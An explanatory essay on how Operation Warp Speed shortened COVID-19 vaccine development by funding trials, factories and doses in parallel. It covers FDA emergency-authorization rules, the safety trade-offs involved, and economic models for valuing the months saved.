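# Operation Warp Speed: buying time with money by running development steps in parallel

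## The vaccine programme and the delay it was meant to shorten

Operation Warp Speed was a US government programme of 2020 and 2021 that tried to shorten the wait for a vaccine against COVID-19. Vaccine makers usually finish human trials before they build large factories or sell doses. The programme paid for trials, factories and doses at the same time, before anyone knew which vaccine would work, and its managers expected to lose some of the money on vaccines that failed. Two vaccines reached the American public before the end of 2020, less than a year after scientists read the genetic code of the virus.

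A warning helps only if the response is ready before the harm arrives. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel that reports on how ready the world is for health emergencies, warned of a "rapidly moving, highly lethal pandemic of a respiratory pathogen". By December doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan were reporting unexplained pneumonia, according to the introduction to *Dose-Dependent Efficacy of a Riboflavin and Ultraviolet Light-Inactivated Whole-Virion SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*. The board was right about the kind of pathogen, but its warning came only three months ahead, and a vaccine takes far longer than that to develop.

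The *lead time* is the time from the decision to respond to a threat until the response is working. For a vaccine, it ends when the population has immunity, so it includes production and delivery as well as research.

Estimates of how long vaccine development normally takes differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts it at about ten years or longer, and the review article *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives more than ten years from the choice of a target to approval. The Department of Defense's *Warp Speed Vaccine Timeline*, a chart from inside the programme, compares a typical process of 73 months, a little over six years, with an accelerated one of 14 months. Any estimate of the time the programme saved therefore has to state which figure it uses as a baseline. Neither is a fair baseline for 2020, because developers facing a pandemic would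 very likely have worked faster than usual even without the programme.

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 is a closer precedent. General Gustave Perna (2021), the programme's chief operating officer, pointed out to a Senate committee in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* that Ebola researchers had animal data before the outbreak began but still needed 12 months to get from the first trials in people to the large trials that test whether a vaccine protects. For COVID-19, the same step took from March to July 2020.

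### The usual order of work

In the exploratory phase, researchers look for a target, which is a part of the virus that the immune system can learn to recognise, and for a candidate vaccine that presents it. For COVID-19 the target was the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. In the preclinical phase, researchers test the candidate in cells and animals to see whether it looks safe and provokes a protective immune response. Animal results predict human results imperfectly, but developers have little other evidence before they first inject people.

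Human trials follow, in three phases. A phase 1 trial usually has fewer than 100 healthy volunteers and mainly tests what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 enrols a few dozen to a few hundred people and tests for early signs that the vaccine works and for common short-term side effects. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand, including people at higher risk of infection, and provides the main evidence on protection and safety.

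Vaccine developers ordinarily wait until after the trials to manufacture on a large scale. They produce some vaccine earlier because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, examines the manufacturing process as part of its review. After the trials, the company files a biologics license application, which typically includes safety data on everyone in the study for at least six months after their last injection. The FDA decides whether the product is safe, pure and potent, and may ask for further studies once it is on the market. Developers can abandon a candidate at any stage, for instance when serious side effects appear.

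Two companies in the programme told GAO auditors that cost was one reason for finishing one phase before starting the next, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), GAO's report to Congress. Each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and each gives a better idea of whether the next will succeed. A company that works in sequence pays for the later phases only for candidates that have succeeded in the earlier ones. The whole process can cost up to $500 million, according to the review *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

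This is sound practice for a company. It gives up some months of sales but never owns a factory for a product that failed. In a pandemic, people die and lose work during those months, and the company bears almost none of that harm.

Money is only part of the reason development steps run in sequence, though. Whatever the budget, researchers should not give a dose to thousands of people until a small group has tolerated it. But builders can put up a factory while the trial is still running, because the trial result only determines whether the factory is needed. The chain of steps that must follow one another is the *critical path*, and its length sets a project's shortest possible duration.

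Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phase 3 trial takes eight months and fitting out a factory takes six. A company that waits until after the trial to fit out the factory needs fourteen months, but doing both at once cuts that to eight. Any further saving would have to come from shortening the trial, because the factory would be ready before the trial ended.

### Money at risk, and the emergency route

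To finish in eight months, somebody has to pay for the factory before the trial results are known. This is called spending *at risk*, because the buyer may lose the money if the results don't justify it. The term refers to money, not to any danger for the people who receive the vaccine. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), one of the two departments that ran the programme, made the same distinction in its *Fact Sheet*, writing that running steps simultaneously raises "the financial risk, but not the product risk".

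Starting production early does not affect the evidence about a vaccine. GAO's audit gives some support to the wider claim that running development steps in parallel did not weaken that evidence either. GAO compared each company's work with the government's standard scale of technical maturity and concluded that development had generally followed traditional practice, with some adaptations. All six companies collected safety and immune-response data from small groups before moving to large ones. However, for four of the six vaccines GAO relied at least partly on what the companies told it, and it did not examine whether the work met the legal tests for authorization.

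*Emergency use authorization* (EUA) also shortened the wait, but it fits the claim less well because it had little to do with money. An EUA is temporary permission from the FDA to use an unlicensed product, or a licensed one in a new way, during a declared emergency. The company has to show that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, which is a lower standard than a licence requires. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a post that accompanied an earlier report, noted that the FDA had already withdrawn emergency authorizations for chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine after finding that they did not work against COVID-19.

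For COVID-19 vaccines the FDA set a higher standard, asking for phase 3 results that showed safety and effectiveness in a "clear and compelling manner". The two vaccines it authorized in December 2020 had each shown about 95 percent efficacy, but participants had been followed for a median of only about two months, whereas a licence application would typically have at least six months of follow-up. The FDA believes most adverse events appear within six weeks of vaccination, so the shorter follow-up probably missed few common side effects. But it left regulators knowing less about rare or late ones and about how long protection lasts. The public accepted that uncertainty in exchange for an earlier vaccine, a risk separate from the billions the government stood to lose on factories.

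### Who ran it, and what they promised

HHS ran the programme with the Department of Defense. Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine research at the drug company GSK, was chief adviser, and Perna, an army general with a background in logistics, was chief operating officer. The secretaries of the two departments oversaw both men. The health agencies involved were the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which funds medical products for emergencies. By Perna's count, the military provided about 100 service members and civilians who knew contracts and supply chains.

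The government announced the programme on 15 May 2020. Its end is harder to date. Little stopped on 24 February 2021, the end date summaries often give, when the work passed to the White House's COVID-19 response team. According to GAO, the government had dropped the name by 20 January, but the partnership between the departments continued. Packard's timeline, published by Marine Corps University, dates a new name and a new agreement between the departments to 1 May 2021, and lists 24 February only as the day the government extended the national emergency. In testimony on 25 February, Perna spoke of the operation as still running. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) records that the renamed group handed its duties to HHS by the end of 2021. Axios' *The symbolic end of Operation Warp Speed* (2023) dates the end of the era to January 2023, when David Kessler, Slaoui's successor, left the government.

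The stated goal was to produce and deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Perna gave the Senate a larger goal of enough supply to vaccinate 300 million Americans by the middle of 2021. Five of the six vaccines that the programme backed needed two doses, so 300 million doses of those would cover 150 million people. Whether the programme met its target depends on which goal is used, though production had not reached even 300 million doses at the time of GAO's audit in February 2021.

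Sources also give several totals for the money. Congress had directed almost $10 billion to the effort. By 31 December 2020 the two departments had obligated, or committed themselves to pay, roughly $13 billion for the development, manufacture and distribution of vaccines. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives more than $18 billion for development and advance purchases. In February 2021 Perna told the Senate of more than $31 billion in contracts. By then the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses. Much of the difference between the totals is probably due to orders growing over time, though Perna did not break his figure down. The $13 billion is the best measure of what the government had committed by the time the first vaccines arrived.

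### Six vaccines on three platforms

A *platform* is a reusable vaccine technology into which developers insert the target of a new virus. Officials began with more than 100 candidates, chose 14, and planned to narrow those to about seven. They wanted several platforms so that a fault in one would not stop the whole effort. They eventually announced support for six vaccines on three platforms.

All six train the immune system on the spike protein, and all can be made without growing the coronavirus, which saved time and removed a hazard. The mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions inside tiny particles of fat, and the recipient's cells follow them to make the protein. The viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions as DNA inside an adenovirus, a relative of common cold viruses that developers have altered so that it cannot reproduce. Protein-subunit vaccines contain the purified spike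 protein itself, usually with an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

| Company | Platform | Doses | Storage temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 2 | −80 to −60°C; up to 5 days at 2 to 8°C |
| Moderna | mRNA | 2 | −25 to −15°C; up to 30 days at 2 to 8°C |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | 1 | Up to 2 years at −20°C; at least 3 months at 2 to 8°C |
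| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 2 | Up to 6 months at 2 to 8°C |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein subunit | 2 | 2 to 8°C |
| Novavax | Protein subunit | 2 | 2 to 8°C |

In the details GAO collected in January 2021, only the two mRNA vaccines had an EUA, although no regulator had ever licensed a vaccine of that type. The protein platform had by far the longest record, including hepatitis B and tetanus vaccines, yet Sanofi and GSK had not started phase 3, so choosing by track record alone would have meant picking the slower vaccines. GAO also classed viral vectors as unproven, which seems to be true only of the United States, since HHS mentions that Janssen's Ebola vaccine, built the same way, already had European approval.

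The first two vaccines to arrive were also the hardest to store, and Pfizer's needed freezers far colder than ordinary ones. Pfizer's agreement with the government was for making and delivering 100 million doses, while other companies, such as Moderna, also received federal money for their trials.

### From sequence to first shots

Chinese authorities published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, scientists at Moderna and the NIH settled the design of their vaccine, and the first volunteer in a phase 1 trial received it on 16 March, 63 days after the design was settled. HHS was already funding some developers before Operation Warp Speed, committing $456 million to Janssen on 30 March and up to $483 million to Moderna on 16 April. The programme was announced on 15 May, 125 days after the sequence was published and more than a third of the way to the first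 vaccinations outside a trial. Moderna and Pfizer both began phase 3 trials on 27 July. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, and the first Americans outside a trial were vaccinated on 14 December, 338 days after the sequence was published.

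## Overlapping the steps of testing

Vaccine companies got through the usual steps of testing faster in 2020 mostly by starting some steps before earlier ones had finished. Some of these overlaps had few drawbacks, others had real ones, and a few steps could not overlap at all.

### Research that came before 2020

Scientists at Moderna and the NIH settled their design two days after the sequence appeared because most of the exploratory work was already done. Coronavirus researchers knew to target the spike protein. They also knew that it changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and that antibodies against its earlier shape are the most likely to block infection. Work on MERS, a related coronavirus, had shown that replacing two of the protein's building blocks holds the spike in that earlier shape. According to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*, Moderna's vaccine carries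 instructions for a spike stabilised in this way, which the company developed with the NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute. Pfizer and BioNTech also used a stabilised spike.

The mRNA technology also predated the pandemic. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* describes two features that make the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine work. Particles of fat protect the mRNA from enzymes that would destroy it and help it enter cells. A chemically modified building block in the mRNA dampens the body's immune reaction to it, so cells make more of the protein. Developers had both features ready and could insert the new sequence.

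Earlier research, not money spent in 2020, also removed a step that would otherwise have held up development. FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), issued in June, required a company to finish animal safety studies of a new type of product with no earlier data before the first injection in a person. If the company had already studied other vaccines made on the same platform, it could ask to use those results instead. One company told GAO that more than ten earlier toxicology studies on its platform had raised no safety concerns, so it saw no need for separate studies of its COVID-19 vaccine.

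A government with the same budget but no tested platform, facing a virus from an unfamiliar family, would have started much further from a vaccine. It is hard to say how much further, but the speed of vaccine development in 2020 may not be the normal result of spending billions quickly.

### Animal studies beside the first human trials

Companies normally finish their animal studies first, to learn whether a dose is likely to be harmful before any volunteer takes it. They then apply to the FDA to begin human trials, and the agency has 30 days to object.

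Researchers were concerned that coronavirus vaccines might cause enhanced respiratory disease, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse. This had happened to infants who received an early vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infection in childhood, and then caught the virus. Some experimental vaccines against SARS and MERS had produced similar lung damage in animals. The direct way to look for the problem is a challenge study, in which researchers vaccinate animals and then expose them to the virus.

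All six companies ran challenge studies, but at least half told GAO that they had not completed certain animal safety and efficacy studies before starting phase 1. They relied on data from other vaccines on the same platform or ran the animal studies alongside the human trial. Some animal studies were still under way in January 2021, when the vaccines were already in late-stage trials.

The FDA allowed this on conditions. A company first had to show in animals that its vaccine produced plenty of antibodies that neutralise the virus, and the type of T-cell response associated with a lower risk of enhanced disease. It could then run phase 1 and the challenge study at the same time, but the FDA expected an answer on enhanced disease before large numbers of people entered phases 2 and 3. The agency also accepted unaudited drafts of toxicity reports, as long as the final versions arrived within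 120 days of the start of the first human trial. Moderna's phase 1 trial began three months before these rules came out, so the FDA presumably agreed the conditions for it with the company directly.

The first volunteers bore the extra risk, and the FDA wanted these small groups to consist of healthy adults with a low risk of severe COVID-19. The phase 3 trials later gave strong evidence against the feared effect. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*, an account of the network that supported those trials, reports that by the end of the blinded part of Moderna's trial, 106 people in the placebo group had developed severe COVID-19, compared with 2 in the vaccine group. Nobody knew this in March 2020, when the first volunteers accepted a risk that a few more months of animal work might have clarified.

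### From phase 1 to phase 3

Trials grow in stages because a small trial can reveal only common problems. In Pfizer's phase 1 trial, each group had 15 people, 12 on the vaccine and 3 on a placebo, according to *COVID-19 vaccine development*. A side effect that affects one person in ten has a more than one-in-four chance of not appearing among 12 people. So a company normally analyses one phase, picks a dose, and discusses the plan with the regulator before starting the next trial.

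Much of the time in testing goes into the gaps between phases. Officials at one company told GAO that they might normally take six months to review phase 2 data before starting phase 3, and would first meet with the FDA about the plan. In 2020 they reviewed the data and began moving to phase 3 in three weeks. This saved more than five months without cutting any trials or volunteers. GAO gives no such figures for the other companies, so it is unclear how typical this was. The company had less time to reconsider, and probably used staff time that it would have spent on other products.

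The FDA shortened the gaps further by accepting what it called seamless designs. One protocol covers several phases, and the company writes down in advance which safety and immune results will allow it to go on, so arguments about what counts as good enough happen before the data arrive. Companies still had to send the FDA a summary at each milestone and get its agreement, and the agency wanted results from a few hundred people for each dose and age group before a phase 3 trial began.

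Pfizer and BioNTech overlapped the steps of testing the most, with a single study that covered all three phases and began on 29 April 2020, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. They started with four mRNA candidates and picked the one that produced neutralising antibodies with fewer reactions such as fever. Moderna ran separate trials that followed one another closely.

| | Moderna | Pfizer/BioNTech |
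|---|---|---|
| First human trial begins | 16 March 2020 | 29 April 2020 |
| Phase 2 | Separate trial, from May 2020 | Part of the combined study |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July 2020 | 27 July 2020 |
| Days from first trial to phase 3 | 133 | 89 |
| Regimen in phase 3 | 2 doses of 100 μg, 28 days apart | 2 doses of 30 μg, 21 days apart |
| COVID-19 cases in the main analysis | 196 | 170 |
| Emergency use authorization | December 2020 | 11 December 2020 |

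Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. A trial is complete only when the last volunteer's follow-up ends, which can be many months after the early safety and antibody results come in. The companies had those early results when they started phase 3, and they collected the later months of observation on the first few dozen people while phase 3 ran. When the FDA considered emergency authorizations, it asked for the phase 1 and 2 safety data because these would cover a longer period than phase 3 could.

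Dosing suffered more from the hurry. One company told GAO that the emergency left no time to find the minimum effective dose. The company chose a dose that people tolerated, that produced a good immune response and had the greatest chance of working, and accepted that it might be higher than necessary.

Moderna's results show why this mattered. Its phase 1 trial gave 45 adults two injections of 25, 100 or 250 μg. *Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that average antibody levels four weeks after the second injection were about 300,000, 783,000 and 1,192,000 units, respectively. The top dose was clearly too strong, since three volunteers who received it had severe side effects. Phase 2 compared 50 μg with 100 μg, and Moderna took only 100 μg into phase 3. The 25 μg dose used a quarter as much material as the 100 μg dose and produced a little under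 two-fifths of the antibodies. If it had protected people nearly as well, the same amount of mRNA would have supplied up to four times as many people while vaccine was scarce.

Nobody could tell from antibody levels whether a lower dose would have protected people. In June 2020 the FDA knew of no laboratory measurement that reliably predicted protection, so the only way to find out was to give the dose to thousands of people and count infections. The FDA was open to trials that compared several vaccines with one placebo group, and a company might likewise have compared a full dose and a lower dose with one placebo group. That would have required thousands more volunteers, and a failed dose would have cost money and brought some awkward publicity. No company did this, though it looks like a reasonable bet given how short the supply was.

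### Counting cases instead of days

A phase 3 vaccine trial of this kind is *event-driven*, meaning that it finishes and reports after a set number of participants have fallen ill rather than on a set date. Pfizer had used this design before the pandemic in a Dutch trial of a pneumonia vaccine. After that trial had collected its cases, the company still expected to spend several months processing the suspected ones.

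Trials work this way because nearly all the information about protection comes from the cases. If two groups are the same size, efficacy is one minus the ratio of cases in the vaccine group to cases in the placebo group. Pfizer counted 8 cases among vaccine recipients and 162 among placebo recipients, a ratio of about 0.05, so efficacy was about 95 percent. Counts of 1 and 20 would have given the same estimate, but chance could have produced much of the difference. The FDA wanted an estimate of at least 50 percent and a confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) whose lower end was above 30 percent.

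Suppose a trial has 20,000 people in each group, the vaccine is 95 percent effective, and the target is 164 cases, close to the 170 that Pfizer counted. If 0.5 percent of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, the placebo group has 100 cases a month and the vaccine group has 5, so the trial reaches its target in about 1.6 months. If only 0.1 percent fall ill each month, the two groups have 21 cases a month, and the same trial takes about 7.8 months.

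| Share of unvaccinated people falling ill each month | Cases a month in the trial | Months to 164 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 210 | 0.8 |
| 0.5% | 105 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 7.8 |

The vaccine, staff and budget are the same in each row, so the difference in speed comes from the epidemic. The widespread infections that made a vaccine urgent also shortened the trial. A country that had the virus under control would have waited much longer for a result. An outbreak can even end before the trial has enough cases, which is why one company told GAO that overlapping trials matter most in an epidemic, as they had during the Ebola outbreak in Africa.

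Money can speed up this step somewhat, because a larger trial collects cases faster. Pfizer planned for 30,000 participants and then enlarged the trial to 44,000. Other things being equal, this shortens the wait for cases by about a third. Companies also used many sites, which gave some protection against the virus fading in any one place. Moderna had 99 in the United States, and Pfizer had 152 in several countries. But enlarging a trial is an expensive way to make up for a low infection rate. At the lowest rate in the table, a trial would need about 78,000 people in each group to reach 164 cases in two months.

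The case rate in Pfizer's trial was close to the one in the middle row. Its placebo group had 162 cases among about 17,500 people over a median of roughly two months, a little under 0.5 percent a month. Moderna's placebo group, followed through the winter, had 744 cases among about 14,200 people over a median of 157 days, around 1 percent a month. These monthly rates are rough because people joined at different times and the case rate rose and fell. Still, infections were common enough in late 2020 that waiting for cases was no longer the main delay.

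### The steps that stayed in sequence

Spending more money can't shorten the interval between the doses of a two-dose vaccine or the time the immune response takes. In Pfizer's phase 3 trial, the vaccine and placebo groups had the same number of cases until about ten days after the first injection. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* gives a similar delay for Moderna's vaccine, with the fullest protection after the second dose.

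Safety follow-up took the longest. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), published in October 2020 when both phase 3 trials were well under way, set out the conditions for an EUA. A company needed a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half the participants had been observed for that long. It also had to have followed well over 3,000 vaccinated people for serious side effects for at least a month, and to have seen about five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, enough to check for enhanced disease.

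Krause and Gruber (2020), who led the FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They argued that it leaves time to evaluate side effects that begin late in the usual six-week window. The first wave of antibodies peaks within about four weeks, and natural immunity to coronaviruses is fairly short, so if a vaccine's protection was going to fade quickly, the decline might begin to show in the second month. They called two months the shortest period that would give some confidence that protection would not fade quickly. Median follow-up in trials of two shingles vaccines was much longer, from 1.3 to 3.9 years.

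Some critics thought the two-month rule was too strict, and others thought it might be too lenient. The Trump administration held up the guidance for weeks because of the rule, according to BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing* (2020), and the president complained on Twitter that it made things harder for the companies. The guidance pushed approval past the election, according to CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*. When the FDA's outside advisers met on 22 October, some experts thought two months might be too short, as Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines* reported, and the World Health Organization had proposed three.

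Observation can't be sped up, so each extra month of it adds a month to the wait. It took up much of Pfizer's phase 3 schedule. The trial began on 27 July. If the company had injected every participant that day, the second doses would have followed on 17 August, and two months of follow-up would have ended on 17 October. The published results cover the period up to 14 November, four weeks later, and recruitment probably accounts for most of the difference. The FDA authorized the vaccine 27 days after that.

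Of the 137 days between the start of Pfizer's phase 3 trial and authorization, the dose interval and safety follow-up took 82, which money could not have shortened. Recruitment took about 28, and more sites and staff might have helped there. The final analysis, the application, the FDA's review and a public meeting of its advisers had to fit into the last 27. Moderna's doses were four weeks apart, so its earliest date was 24 October, compared with 17 October for Pfizer. With twelve weeks between doses, Pfizer's earliest date would have been 19 December.

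The required safety follow-up also limits how much a fast epidemic can speed up a trial. In the worked example, the trial gathers 164 cases in two months when about 0.4 percent of unvaccinated people fall ill each month. At higher rates, the trial reaches its case count sooner, but the company still has to wait for the follow-up to finish. Enlarging the trial can even lengthen that wait, because people who join late lower the median follow-up time.

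The FDA did as much of its own work as it could during the trials. It asked companies to send details of their manufacturing at least a month before they applied, so that its reviewers could read them before the trial ended. It also asked companies to tell it within 24 hours about any interim result they planned to base an application on. The reviewers had to wait for the efficacy data before they could check them and present them to the agency's advisers. The agency promised to publish the advisers' briefing documents at least two business days before they met.

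### Whether anyone skipped a safety step

When the June guidance came out, the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, promised that "we will not cut corners in our decisions", as MLO's *FDA issues guidance on COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) reported. Officials and supporters often made the stronger claim that nobody had skipped a safety step.

It is accurate to say that no steps were skipped in the human trials, since every vaccine that reached the public had been through all three phases, but this is less clear for the animal work. The company that ran no toxicology study on its COVID-19 vaccine omitted a step that developers would normally carry out for each new product, relying instead on more than ten studies of closely related products. Whether that counts as skipping a step depends on how much one believes that vaccines built on the same platform behave alike. GAO notes that platforms tend to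 have predictable safety effects but that the immune response differs with each target, which supports reusing toxicology data but little else.

The claim also leaves out questions the trials were not designed to answer. Each trial tested one dose size on one schedule. When supplies were short in January 2021, some wanted to give twice as many people a single dose, but the trials could not show whether that would work. According to the FDA, about 98 percent of participants in Pfizer's trial and 92 percent in Moderna's had received both doses on schedule, and the trials had generally followed the rest for only a short time. The FDA therefore told vaccinators to keep to the schedule. The gap in the evidence did not make the vaccines less safe, but it may have slowed the protection of the population.

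The trials also left out people who would later need advice about vaccination. GAO examined the protocols of four of the vaccines and found that they enrolled mostly healthy adults and excluded children, pregnant women and people with certain other illnesses, as first phase 3 trials usually do. The FDA had reason to be cautious about pregnancy, and recommended that companies study effects on reproduction in animals before enrolling pregnant women. But a vaccine normally reaches such groups slowly, after further trials, and here the public rollout began within weeks of the first results. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that pregnant women in the priority groups could choose to have the vaccine, but it had no trial data to support a firmer recommendation.

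Authorization then cut short the placebo comparison that would have answered long-term questions. The FDA did not regard an EUA as a reason to end blinded follow-up, in which participants do not know whether they received the vaccine, and it had hoped to follow people for one to two years. But companies offered the vaccine to the placebo group. Moderna's investigators vaccinated these participants between December 2020 and April 2021, and the blinded part of the trial ended on 26 March, according to *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies*. They kept following everyone, but without an unvaccinated group they could no longer tell a late side effect from an illness that would have happened anyway. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*, a review of the immunology, concluded that a long-term blinded study had become impossible. This loss owed more to the vaccine's success than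 to haste, because the companies could hardly have withheld a vaccine with 95 percent efficacy from their own volunteers during the worst winter of the pandemic.

A trial of this size would have missed rare side effects at any speed. In early 2021 the reporting system for side effects showed 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. Pfizer's trial gave its vaccine to about 21,700 people. At 11.1 per million, one would expect a quarter of a case among their first doses, and in fact fewer, because the trial excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. At that rate, Pfizer would have needed to vaccinate about 270,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. Vaccinators learned of the problem within weeks of the rollout, and they could usually treat cases on the spot because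 more than 70 percent began within 15 minutes of the injection.

Some effects took longer to recognise. Moderna's investigators added myocarditis and pericarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle and of the sac around it, to the events they tracked in their trial's booster phase, according to *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*. That phase began in autumn 2021, and the public had been receiving the vaccine since December 2020.

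## Working out what a month is worth and how many candidates to back

Whether it is worth spending money at risk to save time depends on how much a month is worth, how many months the money buys and how likely each vaccine is to work. Economists studied this problem for weapons during the Cold War, and another group applied similar reasoning to vaccines in 2020.

### Paying to finish sooner

In a 1962 book on weapons development, Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer argued that managers can usually finish a project sooner by spending more, whether by hiring more people, starting a test before all the results of the previous one are in, or trying several designs at once. Each further month saved tends to cost more than the last, so managers should keep spending until saving another month would cost more than that month is worth. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls that General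 Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disagreed and insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest.

Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied Air Force policy, showed in 1961 that Schriever could sometimes be right. In his example, which Scherer works through, the Air Force wants a new fighter and does not know which design is best. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and develop a good one if it finds any.

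| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

The second prototype saves both time and money. It costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 percent, and a good design is $50 million cheaper to finish. Further prototypes still save time but raise the total cost. Each month saved costs about $0.65 million with the third prototype and about $2.2 million with the fourth. If a month is worth $1 million, as Nelson assumed, the Air Force should build three.

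Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out a cheaper option: building one prototype, testing it, and building another only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million and the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Compared with building two prototypes at once, this saves $7.6 million but takes almost 15 months longer, so it is the better choice only if a month is worth less than about half a million dollars. Scherer's later calculations gave the same general result, that more attempts should run at once when the finished product is more valuable or any single attempt is less likely to succeed.

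He also objected to putting one fixed price on delay. A late project loses the benefit the finished product would have brought in the meantime, and that benefit can change from month to month. For a vaccine, a month gained before a winter wave is worth far more than one gained when few people are catching the virus.

The atomic bomb project is the best-known case of paying for several approaches at once. In May 1942 US officials backed five methods of producing the material for a bomb, expecting each to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. Officials' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only the favourite would have been risky.

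In an earlier RAND paper, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) gave three conditions under which the approach makes most sense: the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The COVID-19 vaccines met the first two conditions, but met the third only in early testing. A phase 1 trial with a few dozen volunteers is cheap enough to run on many candidates and then drop most of them. Most of the money goes to phase 3 trials and factories, so paying for these for six candidates at once makes sense only if each month saved is worth much more than Nelson's example requires.

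### A break-even rule for one candidate

In Nelson's example the Air Force always gets an aircraft in the end, but a vaccine can fail completely. Suppose a government spends C at risk on a factory for one candidate. The candidate has a chance p of working, paying early makes it available m months sooner, and each of those months is worth V.

If the vaccine works, the government would have paid for the factory anyway, only later, so paying early costs almost nothing extra and gains m months. If the vaccine fails, the government loses C. The spending therefore pays if

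p × m × V > (1 − p) × C

If C = $1 billion, p = 0.3 and m = 3, then 0.9 × V must exceed $0.7 billion, so a month must be worth more than about $0.78 billion.

In the United States in 2020, a vaccine did not have to prevent many deaths to justify spending $0.78 billion for each month gained. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) valued an American life at $7 million and assumed that a death from COVID-19 takes 10 years from a life of 71. That comes to about $1 million for each death, so $0.78 billion equals roughly 790 deaths. The country had recorded 449,020 deaths by 5 February 2021, according to GAO, or more than 37,000 a month over a year. Preventing about 2 percent of those deaths in each month gained would have justified the spending, even without counting damage to the economy.

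The number of months gained is harder to estimate than the value of each month. The gain is the time needed to build the factory or the time left until approval, whichever is shorter. (Ahuja and colleagues print this rule with the cases swapped, but the gains they assume fit the correct version.) Ahuja and colleagues thought a gain of six months was reasonable early in 2020, and a gain of three months later that year, when the leading candidates were near approval.

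Both figures assume that companies would otherwise have waited for approval before building factories. Pfizer built factories at its own risk, though Ahuja and colleagues note that it did not have enough capacity to serve the world in 2021. If a company would have built the same factory at the same time without public money, m is zero and the spending saves no time.

### What a month of the pandemic cost

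The same group of economists, which included Michael Kremer and Susan Athey, estimated the value of vaccine capacity in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, *Science*, 2021). They started from an International Monetary Fund estimate that the pandemic would cost the world $12 trillion in output over two years, or $500 billion a month. They doubled the monthly figure to $1 trillion to allow for illness, death and lost schooling.

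The doubling is a judgement, and it gives a lower figure than other estimates do. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that one estimate of total US losses, $16 trillion over 20 months, would imply global losses of about $3.5 trillion a month if the rest of the world suffered in proportion. Another estimate, based on the cost of closing non-essential businesses, would imply $2.6 trillion a month. Both extrapolations are crude because they assume that the ratio of total harm to lost output is the same in rich and poor countries.

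The authors then assumed that the harm shrinks as people are vaccinated and disappears once 70 percent of the population has had the vaccine. The first doses do the most good because countries give them to older people and health workers. Vaccinating the first quarter of a population removes 40 to 60 percent of the harm, depending on the country. The authors added up the harm that different amounts of capacity would avoid over 24 months. They measured capacity in courses a year, where a course is all the doses one person needs.

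| World capacity (billion courses a year) | Harm avoided ($ trillion) | Added by the last billion ($ trillion) | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

The figure that got the most attention was $17.4 trillion, the value Castillo and colleagues put on their 2021 baseline of 3 billion courses. That is an average of $5,800 a course, but much of the value comes from the first billion. A government deciding whether to spend more needs the value of the next billion, which Castillo and colleagues put at $576 billion if the new capacity opened in July 2021 and $989 billion if it opened in April. That is $576 to $989 a course, compared with the $6 to $40 that governments were paying.

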